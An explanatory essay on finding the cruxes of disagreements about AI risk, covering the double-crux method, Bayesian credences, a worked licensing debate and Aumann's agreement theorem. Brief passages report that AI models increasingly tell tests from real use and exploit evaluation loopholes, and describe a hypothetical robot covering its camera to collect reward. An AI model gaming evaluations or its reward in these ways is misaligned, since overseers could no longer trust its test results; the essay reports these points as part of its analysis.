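# Finding the cruxes of disagreements about AI, and how far they lie in models of human behaviour

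## What is a crux, and where do assumptions about people enter arguments about AI?

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous it is. Some expect that systems more capable than any human will one day escape human control, with results as bad as extinction. Others know the same research and use the same products, but think this outcome is too unlikely to plan for. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts to assess the evidence. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report found that experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely.

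Disputes like this one often stall because each side attacks the other's conclusion instead of the beliefs behind it. A *crux* is a belief such that, if you changed your mind about it, you would also change your mind about the conclusion. *Double Crux*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming. One believes that crocodiles live in it and the other believes that none do. Either person would change their mind about swimming if they changed their mind about the crocodiles, so the belief is a crux for both. A crux that two people share but disagree about is called a *double crux*, which is also the name of the method for finding it.

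Cruxes about AI are less tidy. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the example of someone who works on AI safety because she believes that transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) will arrive within a few decades, and who would work on something else if she stopped believing that. Shlegeris (2020) described one of his own cruxes in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a talk to students at Stanford. He would give AI safety a lower priority if he thought that whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running it on a computer, would arrive before AI as capable as people. Emulation was not part of the argument that had first persuaded him, at fifteen. He took this gap as a reason to write out every step an argument needs and put question marks beside the steps one cannot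 yet defend.

His crux is specific to the conclusion that he should work on AI safety now. Someone could expect emulation to come first and still think advanced AI is extremely dangerous. So asking for a person's cruxes "about AI" makes little sense without saying which claim about AI is in dispute.

### Reasons that carry no weight

Most people can give several reasons for what they think, but some of those reasons have no influence on their view. In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky described how strangers dismissed his claims about superintelligent machines because he had no PhD. He doubted that a PhD would have changed their minds, and expected that they would then have asked for tenure at a major university. The same people raised no such objection when he talked about human rationality. In his account, they rejected the idea because it sounded like science fiction, then searched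 for a justification and found the missing degree. Yudkowsky calls the reason that actually decides the matter the *true rejection*.

To test whether a reason is a crux, you can imagine that it is false and see whether you would still hold the conclusion. Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter from the handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, applies this test to school dress codes. Suppose I favour them because they reduce distraction and soften class differences, and you show me good evidence that they do neither. I may then drop my support, or I may find that I still want dress codes, which means I had another reason that I never stated. Sabien also notes that the confusion can be deliberate, since a person who wants to win has an incentive to bury the true crux in a list of eleven supporting points and let the opponent waste time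 on the other ten.

The definition works less well, though, when a conclusion rests on several beliefs together. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that there need not be one true objection, since many factors can add up to a judgment. CFAR conceded something similar in its original essay on the method, which allows for a person with eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough to support the conclusion. The person could drop any one of the eight and still reach the conclusion, so none of them is a crux on the strict definition, even though each lends support. To describe such a person, we need beliefs that come in degrees.

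### Credence, prior and likelihood ratio

A *credence* is how probable a person takes a claim to be, as a number from 0 to 1. The view that rational credences obey the laws of probability is the core of what philosophers call Bayesianism, after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out its mathematics. One of those laws shows what a crux looks like in numbers. Write P(A | B) for the credence in A on the supposition that B is true. Then

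P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B).

Let A be "the lake is unsafe" and B be "there are crocodiles in it", and suppose both swimmers would give A a probability of 0.95 if there were crocodiles and 0.05 if there were not. If one swimmer has credence 0.9 in B and the other 0.1, then by the law of total probability their credences in A are 0.86 and 0.14. Their disagreement about A comes entirely from their disagreement about B, because they agree on how likely A is with or without crocodiles. If B were an idle reason, P(A | B) and P(A | not B) would be nearly the same, and settling B would barely change their disagreement about A. Between these extremes, a reason can be more or less of a crux, which is the right way to think of the person with eight co-cruxes.

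Credences also have to change when evidence comes in. A *prior* is a credence held before a given piece of evidence arrives. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it takes its simplest form in odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

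*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates the rule with a medical test. Suppose that one patient in five has a certain illness, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 3 to 4. A doctor whose credence that the patient was sick started at 0.2 should now raise it to 3/7, or about 0.43.

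Suppose a colleague who knows something about the patient's history started at even odds. The same test takes her to 3 to 1, a credence of 0.75. The two doctors interpret the result in the same way but still disagree about as much as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when everyone knows how strongly the hypothesis predicts the data, any remaining dispute must come from the priors.

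Evidence in arguments about AI rarely has measured error rates, as a medical test does. For example, nobody has measured how often a company publishes a safety policy when it means to keep it, or how often it publishes one when it doesn't. Anyone who treats such a policy as evidence has to estimate the likelihood ratio from background beliefs about companies. Someone who thinks companies publish these policies mainly for show will put the ratio close to 1 and barely change their mind, while someone who trusts corporate promises more will change theirs considerably. Assumptions about people can therefore affect both what someone believes at the start and how much each new fact changes that belief.

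### Some terms from AI

A *large language model* is a computer program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Once trained, it can answer questions or write code. In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts, a *reward function* gives the result a numerical score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers commonly apply this to language models by having people choose between outputs and rewarding the kind those people prefer.

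An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Whether an AI system "pursues" anything is itself disputed. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that language models have no goals, so nothing in them can diverge from human values, and that training on human preferences only changes the statistical relation between inputs and responses. On this view, researchers who search the machine for bad intentions will neglect the institutions that keep its use accountable. The objection seems stronger as advice about where to look for remedies than as a reason to stop worrying. A system can behave in ways its makers did not intend and cannot easily stop, whether or not anything inside it counts as a goal.

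### Three places where people come in

A *model of human behaviour* is a person's working assumptions about what motivates people and how they and their institutions act. Hardly anyone writes such a model down. Sabien describes disagreements in general as clashes between models, in which each person draws conclusions from their own base assumptions and habits of analysis. Assumptions about people enter arguments about AI at three different points.

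Nobody has met a machine that surpasses humans at everything, so people who wonder what one would want tend to start from the capable people they have met. Suppose a woman has noticed that clever, ambitious people collect money and influence, and she expects a cleverer machine to do the same. Her friend thinks people crave status because evolution built the craving into them, and he sees no reason for an engineered system to share it. Neither has any evidence about such a machine, so their disagreement is about why humans want what they want.

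The question came up at Shlegeris's talk, when a listener suggested that an AI that refused to do anything good for us might have no interest in doing anything bad either. Shlegeris thought this unlikely. Some arguments try to avoid relying on evidence from humans at all, notably the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Someone convinced by this thesis can change their whole view of human ambition and remain just as worried about AI.

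**People as builders, buyers and regulators.** An AI system does nothing until somebody pays for it, and its effects then depend on how companies, customers and governments behave. Shlegeris argued that the effects of a human-level AI depend heavily on the price of running it. At $500,000 an hour, he said, the world would hardly change, because almost no one would pay that for an average person's work, but at $10 an hour the effects would be wild. A listener replied that people would run it anyway, as they already did with quantum computers that could do nothing an ordinary computer couldn't. Shlegeris guessed that spending on those was some tens of millions of dollars a year. Another listener told him that President Trump had signed a bill for $1.2 billion, apparently to avoid falling behind China, and expected something similar to happen with AI.

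The participants began with the cost of computing and ended up discussing whether governments spend by calculation or out of rivalry. Shlegeris accepted much of this but kept his conclusion, arguing that nobody could afford to run such a costly machine for long enough to do harm. So the assumption about spending was part of his argument but not a crux for him.

Regulation raises the same kind of question with more at stake. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: if they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, and most such efforts remained voluntary. Two people who accept every technical forecast in the assessment could still disagree about whether that record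 is reassuring, if they expect different behaviour from firms when promises become expensive to keep, or from governments when the warning signs are ambiguous.

**People as designers with limited foresight.** Engineers choose the training data and write the reward function, but they still don't know everything the finished system will do. For example, if designers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera registers no dirt, the robot could also earn the reward by covering the camera. One observer sees this as an ordinary bug that engineers will find in testing and fix, as they have with other machines. Another expects designers to keep overlooking such things, and thinks a single oversight could be disastrous if the system is powerful enough.

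Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. This fact about machines should lower anyone's confidence in tests somewhat, but how much depends partly on whether you expect the people who run the tests to adapt in time.

A person's views on these three matters need not go together. Someone can consistently trust engineers' foresight but distrust their employers, or think people are kind by nature but very bad at predicting how the things they build will behave. So we can infer little about someone's views on AI from whether she is an optimist or a pessimist about human nature.

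### The claim under test

One bold hypothesis is that disagreement about AI traces back to models of human behaviour. A version of it appears in the original abstract of *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD that analyses opinions about AI risk voiced on the Lex Fridman podcast. The paper attributes disputes about existential risk to different causal beliefs about design and emergence in complex systems, and disputes about jobs to different views on whether theories drawn from past technologies still apply. It finds little disagreement about moral values in either dispute, and proposes that both "can be described in terms of differing views" on how bounded human rationality is, meaning how limited people are in what they can know and work out.

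That wording is more cautious than the hypothesis, because the disputes could be described this way even if a change of view about human rationality would not change anyone's conclusion. Bounded rationality is also most directly relevant to foresight, and much less to what goals a machine would have or whether a government would act. Some cruxes seem to have little to do with people. Shlegeris's belief about brain emulation, for example, is mainly about how hard it is to scan a brain.

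A model of human behaviour can explain a disagreement about AI only if changing what someone believes about people, while holding her technical beliefs fixed, would change her credence in catastrophe. How often it would, and by how much, are empirical questions.

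## How do two people find the belief their disagreement turns on?

You cannot run that test on someone until you know which beliefs her conclusion depends on, and she may not know herself. In the double-crux method, she tries to find out by talking with someone who disagrees with her. According to its LessWrong entry, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) developed the method, and Duncan Sabien, then an instructor there, described it in a 2017 essay that preceded his handbook chapter. Eli Tyre, who says he has taught the method more than anyone else at CFAR, has since published several posts about what works in practice.

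In the method described in Sabien's handbook chapter on LessWrong, two people have succeeded once they accept the same if-then statements, such as that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and shouldn't if they don't. The two may still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying, but they can investigate that together.

### What both people need to bring

Sabien's essay set four preconditions, which the LessWrong contributor Raemon lists in *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*. Each person has to accept that they might be wrong, trust that the other is trying to find the truth, believe that the question has a true answer, and want to know it. Raemon adds dozens of helpful skills, such as noticing when you have become defensive, and says the list's length matters more than its contents.

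The handbook chapter defends the presumption of good faith with an analogy to drawing marbles from a bag in which 70% are black and 30% white. If you guess the colour of each marble as it comes out, your best strategy is to guess black every time, which is right 70% of the time. Many people mix in a few whites because the sequence then looks more realistic. Someone who guesses white at random 30% of the time will be right in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Sabien argues that if most people argue honestly, you will likewise misjudge the fewest people by presuming that everyone does, unless you have clear evidence against a particular person.

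This argument assumes that most people are honest and that all mistakes are equally bad. Both assumptions seem reasonable among friends. At a hearing on AI regulation, though, some witnesses may have a financial stake in their testimony, and a legislator could lose far more by trusting a dishonest witness than by doubting an honest one.

### A dispute about licensing, step by step

The handbook gives five steps: find a disagreement, operationalize it (restate it in terms of what people could do or observe), seek double cruxes, "resonate", and repeat. Suppose two friends, Ruth and Owen, try them on a question about AI.

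**Finding the disagreement.** Ruth thinks governments should license the training of large AI models, and Owen thinks they shouldn't. The chapter also applies the method to differences in confidence, such as when one person thinks a claim is 60% likely and the other thinks it is 90% likely.

**Operationalizing it.** When they talk about a "license", Ruth has been picturing something like the permit for a nuclear power station, and Owen students filling in forms before they can do their homework. They settle on a specific proposal: a company must obtain a permit before it trains any model that costs more than $500 million to train, and an agency may refuse if the company has no adequate plan for testing the result. They still disagree, so the word "license" wasn't the whole problem. In other disagreements, the wording is the whole problem. The chapter retells a story about Sherman Kent, a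 CIA analyst in the 1950s. His colleagues had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but they meant anything from 20% to 80% by it. In *New post: Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, Tyre estimates that about half of disagreements disappear at this stage, though that is his impression and not a count.

**Seeking double cruxes.** The handbook suggests that each person list their own cruxes and then compare. Tyre does not endorse following the five steps in order. He finds that double cruxes emerge more often when you check whether a point your partner just made is a crux for you. In *The Basic Double Crux pattern* he reduces the search to four questions, which a third person can ask as facilitator. Have we understood the first person's point? Would she change her mind about the conclusion if the point were false? Does the second person think the point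 is true? Would he change his mind about the conclusion if he came to agree with her about the point?

Ruth starts by saying that a very capable model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Owen repeats this back, and she confirms that he has it right. She says she would drop the idea of licensing if no model could do anything of the kind, so the belief is a crux for her. But Owen also expects such models to exist, so this belief cannot be the source of their disagreement.

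Owen then says that permits would shut out small companies. Ruth asks him to imagine an exemption for small companies that worked perfectly. He realizes he would still oppose licensing, so his worry about small companies, though sincere, is not a crux. When she asks why, he says licensing is pointless because no company wants to be blamed for a catastrophe, and one that found its model was dangerous would keep it off the market anyway.

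Ruth puts this in a sentence, "Firms hold back a dangerous product without being forced to." Owen agrees that this is what he means, and says that if he learned it was false, he would want somebody to force them. Ruth thinks it is false, because a company that waits will lose its customers to one that doesn't. If she came to believe it, she would see the permit as paperwork for what companies already do. The sentence has passed all four questions, so it is a double crux.

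**Resonating.** Each of them spends some time imagining both answers and watches for hesitations. Owen pictures a world in which companies have repeatedly released dangerous models, and he notices that he still doesn't want the permits, because he is imagining an agency whose staff understand less than the applicants do and hope to work for them later. So his crux has a second part, which is that an agency could tell a dangerous model from a safe one. In *A taxonomy of Cruxes*, Tyre calls this a *conjunctive crux*, because Owen would change his mind about the permits only if he changed it about both parts. Ruth amends the proposal so that outside testers they both trust will examine the models. Owen's answer now does depend on the claim about firms. They still disagree about government agencies, and they write that down for another day.

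**Repeating.** Ruth and Owen now treat the sentence about firms as a new disagreement and go back to the beginning.

### Turning the crux into something they can check

Their sentence has three vague phrases. They agree to call a model "dangerous" if its results on the developer's own pre-release tests reach a limit the developer had already published. If they defined it by whether the product later hurt people, they would be judging in hindsight. "Hold back" will mean that the developer cancels the release or delays it until new protections bring the results under the limit.

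They find it harder to agree on what "without being forced" means. Owen counts a company that fears lawsuits as acting voluntarily, but Ruth says the courts are forcing it. The difference matters because if companies show restraint only because they expect to pay damages, the natural remedy might be stricter liability law, which neither had considered. They decide to count only direct orders from a government as force, and to record any threat of lawsuits separately.

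They then need cases, and the obvious sources would each favour one side. Court records mostly cover products that companies released and that did harm. Firms like to publicize their restraint in announcements, but a product they cancel quietly may leave no public trace. To avoid these biases, Ruth and Owen have to choose their cases before anyone knows how they end. They could follow every developer that has published limits of this kind and record, over the next two years, what it does each time one of its models reaches a limit.

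Ruth expects developers to release the model regardless in about half of such cases, and Owen expects it in about one in ten. Suppose six models reach a limit and only one is released. If the cases are independent, the probability of that result is 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.35 on Owen's view and 6 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.09 on Ruth's, a likelihood ratio of about 3.8 in Owen's favour. If Ruth began with a credence of 0.2 that Owen was right, and treats these two rates as the only possibilities, she should raise it to about 0.49.

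The developers in this check set their own limits and run their own tests, so a company could choose limits that no model would ever reach. Ruth might also learn little from six cases with no rival close behind if the seventh has one. She and Owen should agree on such exceptions beforehand, because afterwards each will be tempted to find the ones that suit them.

### When no shared crux turns up

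Owen's crux had two parts, and some people name many more. Tyre finds two parts common and three uncommon, and he thinks a ten-part crux is implausible because most people can't keep that many things in mind. When someone gives a long list, he suspects that one belief underlies most of the items, so he tries a crude summary, such as "companies can't be trusted", to see whether that is a crux.

If the summary fails too, Sabien has the pair write down every consideration and discuss them one at a time. People jump from one worry to the next unless they can see that the others are written down and will be discussed. If one person has a clear crux and the other has none, he advises working on the first person's.

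Some cruxes pass the test but still don't help. In a comment on *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, a participant in a session that Tyre ran said he and his partner had disagreed about whether advertising does more harm than good. Their crux was how bad the bad parts of advertising are, which he felt only restated the original question. Ruth and Owen could have made the same mistake by settling on "untested models are dangerous enough to require permits".

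Other cruxes work in only one direction. In Tyre's example, an employee tells the owner of a small business that a project would bankrupt the company. The owner would drop the project if she believed this, but if she learned it was false, she still wouldn't know whether the project was a good idea.

Sometimes the two people don't know enough about the subject. A commenter on the handbook chapter described discussing, with several people who practised double crux, a question much like whether a surgeon was cutting a patient correctly. None of them knew any medicine, but they kept looking for a testable belief among the things they already thought instead of opening a textbook. Anyone who discusses AI regulation without having read a proposed law is in a similar position.

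### Assumptions nobody has put into words

Owen had probably never said to himself that firms hold back dangerous products. He found this belief by noticing that his opinion hadn't changed when Ruth took away the reason he had given for it.

Tyre distinguishes two kinds of crux. You find a *causal crux* by asking why you believe something, which leads back to the belief's causes. You find an *evidential crux* by asking what you could observe that would change your mind, and it is a consequence of the belief rather than a reason for it. For example, a man who thought that advertising destroys value said he would reconsider if he learned that beer commercials didn't. Beer commercials were the case he felt surest about, not the reason for his view, so if he was wrong about them, he expected to be wrong in general.

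The second route suits people who can't explain their reasoning. Owen may have no theory of corporate behaviour but still be able to say what he expects a given company to do. Tyre recommends giving such a person many examples and varying them until you can see which details change the answer. So Ruth asks about a firm whose model might injure its own customers, and Owen is sure the firm would wait. He gives the same answer when she adds a competitor one month behind. Then she asks about a model that might help a criminal on another continent, in a way no one could ever trace to the firm, and he hesitates.

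Owen seems to believe that companies fear blame, which is a narrower claim than that they avoid causing harm. He had not seen the difference because, in most of the cases he knew about, avoiding blame meant avoiding harm. With AI, a company could cause harm without being blamed, for instance if many companies sell similar models and nobody can tell which one a criminal used. So Owen's model of human behaviour may be quite accurate and still give him less reassurance about AI than he thought.

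People often refuse to imagine that they are wrong. Another commenter on *The Basic Double Crux pattern* gave the example of someone who is asked what he would think if vaccines caused autism and only repeats that they don't. Tyre agrees that this is common, and worse in public, where calling a claim a crux can sound like endorsing it. He also thinks that the refusal sometimes protects a reason the person hasn't stated. In 2020 he asked someone, in effect, whether they would think differently about the Black Lives Matter protests if the leaders were mistaken about how to bring about change. The conversation twice drifted off the question. When Tyre pointed this out, they worked out that the person saw the protests partly as a strategy and partly as an expression of pain, and that a mistaken strategy was no reason to tell people in pain to be quiet.

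The people in this conversation trusted each other and had practice at it. When Tyre facilitates a real dispute, he prefers to set aside at least four hours, and he spends most of that time dealing with defensiveness and working out what each person means.

### Steelmanning, the ideological Turing test and bets

To *steelman* a view is to build the strongest argument you can for it, whether or not anyone who holds the view would use that argument. If Ruth steelmans the case against licensing, she might argue that companies would move their training to countries without permits. This is a good test of her own position, since she may find she has no answer. However, Owen has never worried about other countries, so she learns nothing about his reasons and could refute the argument completely without changing his mind.

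The *ideological Turing test* measures how accurately you can state the other side's view, rather than how strong you can make it. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in 2011 and named it after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. In Caplan's test, people who hold the view try to tell your statement of it from those of genuine believers. To pass, Ruth would have to know which arguments opponents of licensing actually use and which points they think too obvious to argue for. She could pass and still not know which of those points Owen would have to give up before he changed his mind. Tyre's first question is a small version of the same test, since he looks for a short statement of the person's point that the person will enthusiastically accept.

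A bet can show how confident someone is. Suppose Ruth and Owen consider a ticket that pays $1 if the next developer whose model reaches its limit releases the model anyway. Ruth puts the probability at 0.5 and Owen at 0.1, so at any price between 10 and 50 cents she should be glad to buy the ticket and he should be glad to sell it. If Owen won't sell at 30 cents, he may be less sure than he sounded, although he may also dislike gambling. Betting also forces them to operationalize their disagreement, because they have to agree on a date and on who decides the outcome. But nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so people who disagree about catastrophe have to bet on something that would happen sooner and argue about what it would show.

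A bet also doesn't show why each person holds their view. Gregory Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, mentions that he and Carl Shulman had bet on whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, was doing good research. Lewis expected to think much better of MIRI's work if he lost. He saw no reason for Shulman to change his mind as much if Shulman lost, since Shulman's good opinion might rest on other evidence.

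### Do considered beliefs have a hinge at all?

Lewis thinks the lopsided bet reflects a more general problem. He argues that on subjects where reasonable people differ, most beliefs rest on many considerations, and changing your mind about any one of them would not reverse the conclusion. Lewis doubts that God exists, partly because evil exists. He expects he would remain fairly sceptical even if someone convinced him that this argument failed. A believer who became convinced that it succeeded might still believe for other reasons. Single cruxes should therefore be rare, and pairs of people who share one should be much rarer.

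The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. Suppose Ruth starts at even odds on licensing and has ten independent considerations in its favour, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Together they give odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and so a credence of about 0.98. If Owen persuades her that one of the ten is worthless, her credence falls only to about 0.97.

Lewis prefers a procedure he has seen very able philosophers use. Each person names the considerations that most influence their view. The two then rank these by how much discussing each is likely to change either person's view, and discuss them in that order, moving on when they stop making progress. They don't expect any one item to decide the matter, and they stop if reading would teach them more than talking. Lewis grants that the habits around double crux, such as curiosity and a willingness to change one's mind, are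 good. But he thinks people who already have those habits gain nothing further by looking for a double crux.

Tyre replies that it would be strange for two people to differ on so many separate considerations at once. If Ruth and Owen each chose a side on ten considerations by tossing a coin, they would disagree on all ten only once in 1,024 times. When two people do disagree on every consideration, their positions probably have a common source, and that source is the crux. In his direct answer to Lewis, Tyre gave the example of someone with many reasons to think that objects fall at 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments. She would set all of them aside at once if she learned she was on the moon.

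The coin-toss argument is weaker than it looks. People argue about licensing because they disagree, so they are not a random pair. Their views on companies, regulators and markets do seem to cluster, but the common source may not be a belief that anyone can check. It could be twenty years of working for a decent employer or a bad one, and Lewis himself suspects that many disagreements rest on private experience and intuition of this sort.

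Sabien replied to Lewis that he thinks most people change their minds suddenly and collect supporting reasons afterwards, rather than weighing up their evidence, so one belief often matters far more than the rest of the list. He accepted that careful reasoners would then have fewer cruxes to find. He said he would value the method highly if people could find double cruxes in 40 to 70% of disagreements, and would lean towards giving it up if the figure were 10 to 25%, but neither he nor Lewis had a count of how often people could find them.

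Lewis answered that if careful thinkers have few cruxes, then having one may be a sign of careless thinking. Suppose people who study regulation weigh a dozen factors, while Ruth and Owen let everything depend on whether firms show restraint. If they settle that question and agree, they will become more confident in a view that still ignores the other eleven. This is a good reason to ask whether so much should depend on a double crux after finding one, but a weaker reason not to look for one, since Ruth and Owen could hardly discover any other way that they were relying on a single belief.

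### What evidence is there that the method works?

There is very little evidence that the technique works, and nearly all of it is testimony from people who teach or use it. The handbook chapter says that the technique has met with some preliminary success and "has yet to receive formal study". Sabien said in his exchange with Lewis that CFAR had taught it to several hundred people at workshops, and to well over a thousand counting short classes elsewhere. His impression was that more of them had found it useful than not.

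Lewis was not persuaded, because many of those participants had paid thousands of dollars to attend and had enjoyed the company, and the staff who judged the technique had also developed it. He noted that alternative medicine can produce far more satisfied customers.

Other users have reported failure. A commenter on Raemon's *Musings* twice tried to discuss a practical question and ended up debating how to add together different people's welfare, even though both parties were utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on total welfare. He asked for a full public record of a successful conversation, and knew only of a summary of one. Two people who had watched the summarized conversation live disagreed about its value. One said that most of their understanding of the method came from watching it, while the other noted that the participants could have changed each other's minds without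 discussing the points that mattered to the audience.

CFAR staff recommend the method for fairly specific situations. Dan, a staff member, listed examples such as two founders who disagree about whether their startup should concentrate on improving its product. In such cases, the two people will act on the answer, neither has already worked out a detailed model, and each is among the other's best sources of information. Two officials drafting a licensing law together would fit this description fairly well. Ruth and Owen fit it less well, because neither will decide the policy and most of what they need to know is in company records.

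The nearest thing to an experiment is a workshop comparison that Sabien described to Lewis. Tyre and a colleague, Lauren Lee, taught double crux to half the participants, while Sabien talked with the other half about what makes truth-seeking conversations go well or badly. When the participants later tried to resolve real disagreements, the double-crux group did noticeably better. Sabien gave no figures, and he acknowledged that nobody had told the second group to restate their disagreements as concrete observations or predictions. That instruction could account for much of the difference, since Tyre attributes about 60% of the method's power to being specific.

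## Why do honest reasoners not simply converge?

Suppose that Ruth and Owen trust each other, have made their question about firms specific, and have told each other how confident they are, but still disagree. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who meet a few conditions cannot disagree in this way, so when honest people do, at least one of the conditions must be false of them. If Ruth merely knows things that Owen doesn't, more conversation should resolve the disagreement, but it may not if they started from different priors.

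### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) represented what a person knows by sorting possibilities into groups. Each way the world might be is a *state*, and states that Ruth cannot tell apart go in the same group. Every state belongs to exactly one group, and the groups together are her *information partition*. Ruth knows only which group contains the true state. Her credence in an event is the prior probability of the states in that group where the event happens, divided by the prior probability of the whole group.

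An event is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it happened, each knows that the other knows, each knows that the other knows that they know, and so on without end. If Ruth and Owen both watch a glass fall off a table and see each other watching, the fall is common knowledge. If each sees it through a separate keyhole, they both know about it, but it isn't common knowledge.

Aumann's theorem is that if two people have the same prior, and their credences in an event are common knowledge, then those credences are equal. This holds even if they have quite different evidence and neither knows what the other's evidence is. The first condition, which economists call the *common prior* assumption, means that the two would have the same credences if they had the same information.

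To see why the theorem holds, suppose that Ruth's credence in some event A is 0.7, that Owen's is 0.4, and that both numbers are common knowledge. Let C be the smallest set of states for which it is common knowledge that the true state lies inside. C must consist of whole groups from Ruth's partition, because if it cut through one of them, she couldn't rule out the part left outside. In every one of these groups her credence in A is 0.7, since otherwise her credence would not be common knowledge. So for each group G in C,

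P(A and G) = 0.7 × P(G).

Adding up the groups gives P(A and C) = 0.7 × P(C), so the probability of A given C is 0.7. But C also consists of whole groups from Owen's partition, and the same addition over his groups gives 0.4. These two values contradict each other if both people use the same P.

### A conversation about four cards

Aumann gave a small example to show that knowing each other's credences isn't enough to make two people agree. Put in terms of cards, a dealer draws one of four cards numbered 1 to 4, each equally likely. She tells Ruth only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and she tells Owen only whether it is a 4. Both know these rules. They want to know whether the card is one of the pair 1 and 4, rather than a 2 or a 3. The card is a 1.

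Ruth's partition is {1,2} and {3,4}, and Owen's is {1,2,3} and {4}. Ruth knows that the card is 1 or 2, so her credence is 1/2. Owen knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence, because Owen knows that Ruth's would be 1/2 whether the card was low or high, and Ruth knows that Owen has ruled out the 4. But Owen thinks the card might be a 3, and in that case Ruth would not know whether his credence was 1/3 or 1. His credence therefore isn't common knowledge, so they can disagree.

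Ruth and Owen now take turns announcing their credences. Ruth says 1/2, and Owen learns nothing, because she would have said that with any card. Owen says 1/3, which rules out the 4, because with a 4 he would have said 1. Ruth had already ruled it out, so she says 1/2 again. From this Owen learns that the card is 1 or 2, because if Ruth had heard "high", she would have concluded from his last announcement that the card was a 3 and said 0. Owen now says 1/2 as well.

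Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such exchanges always end in agreement if the two people share a prior and their partitions are finite. Agreement may take a long time, however. For any number of steps, there is a case in which both people repeat their conflicting numbers until the last step and then agree. A listener who heard only the numbers in the card game might think that Ruth was stubborn and Owen gave in, though Owen changed his mind for a good reason.

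Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis later showed, in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), that any finite series of announcements could be the start of a rational conversation, unless one person claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. For instance, a rational expert might say 3/4 three times while a rational student answers 1/4 twice and then switches to 3/4. So you can't prove from a transcript alone that two people are being irrational. But the proof works by inventing states and probabilities to fit the transcript, so it doesn't show that the people in any particular argument are likely to be rational.

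### Agreement without sharing what you know

Two people may agree without having used most of their evidence. Suppose Ruth sees the result of one fair coin toss, Owen sees the result of another, and they want to know whether the two coins match. Each will put the probability at 1/2, so they agree immediately, but if they had told each other what they saw, they would have known the answer. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, use a similar example with two bits to explain why agreement isn't the same as pooling information.

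Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis described such cases as rare, because they depend on exact coincidences. If Owen's coin landed heads 51% of the time, Ruth would say 0.51 after seeing heads and 0.49 after seeing tails, and Owen could tell from her number what she had seen. But real people round their credences to "about even", so they probably lose information much more often than the mathematics implies.

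A credence also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Each tosses it once, and one gets heads while the other gets tails. Their credences that the next toss will be heads are 2/3 and 1/3, and after exchanging these numbers both move to 1/2. They would have announced the same two numbers if each had tossed the coin four times, with one getting three heads and the other three tails. A person who doesn't know how many tosses the other made may reasonably give more weight to her own, and the two may then need several more rounds of exchanging credences before they agree. Ruth's low opinion of firms could likewise rest on one bad story or on a thousand inspection reports, so Owen has good reason to ask about her evidence as well as her credence.

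### How long would they have to talk?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), began with the conjecture that honest people disagree because they would have to talk for an absurdly long time to reach agreement. He proved something close to the opposite. Say that two people nearly agree if their credences are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. If they share a prior and take turns announcing their credences, they will nearly agree after at most

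1 / (δ × ε²)

messages, however much each of them knows. To get within 0.25 of each other with probability 3/4, they need at most 64 messages. To get within 0.1 with probability 0.9, they need at most 1,000.

The proof tracks the average square of a person's credence over all states. Someone who hasn't seen the result of a fair coin toss has a credence of 1/2 in heads however it landed, so the average square is 1/4. Someone who has seen it has a credence of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so the average square is 1/2. In general, the average square rises as people learn more. As long as two people don't nearly agree, each message lifts the listener's average square more than δε² above the speaker's. The average square can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

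The number of messages needed grows at the same rate even if Ruth can say only whether her credence is higher than, lower than or about the same as an eavesdropper would expect. So lack of time to talk doesn't seem to explain most disagreement.

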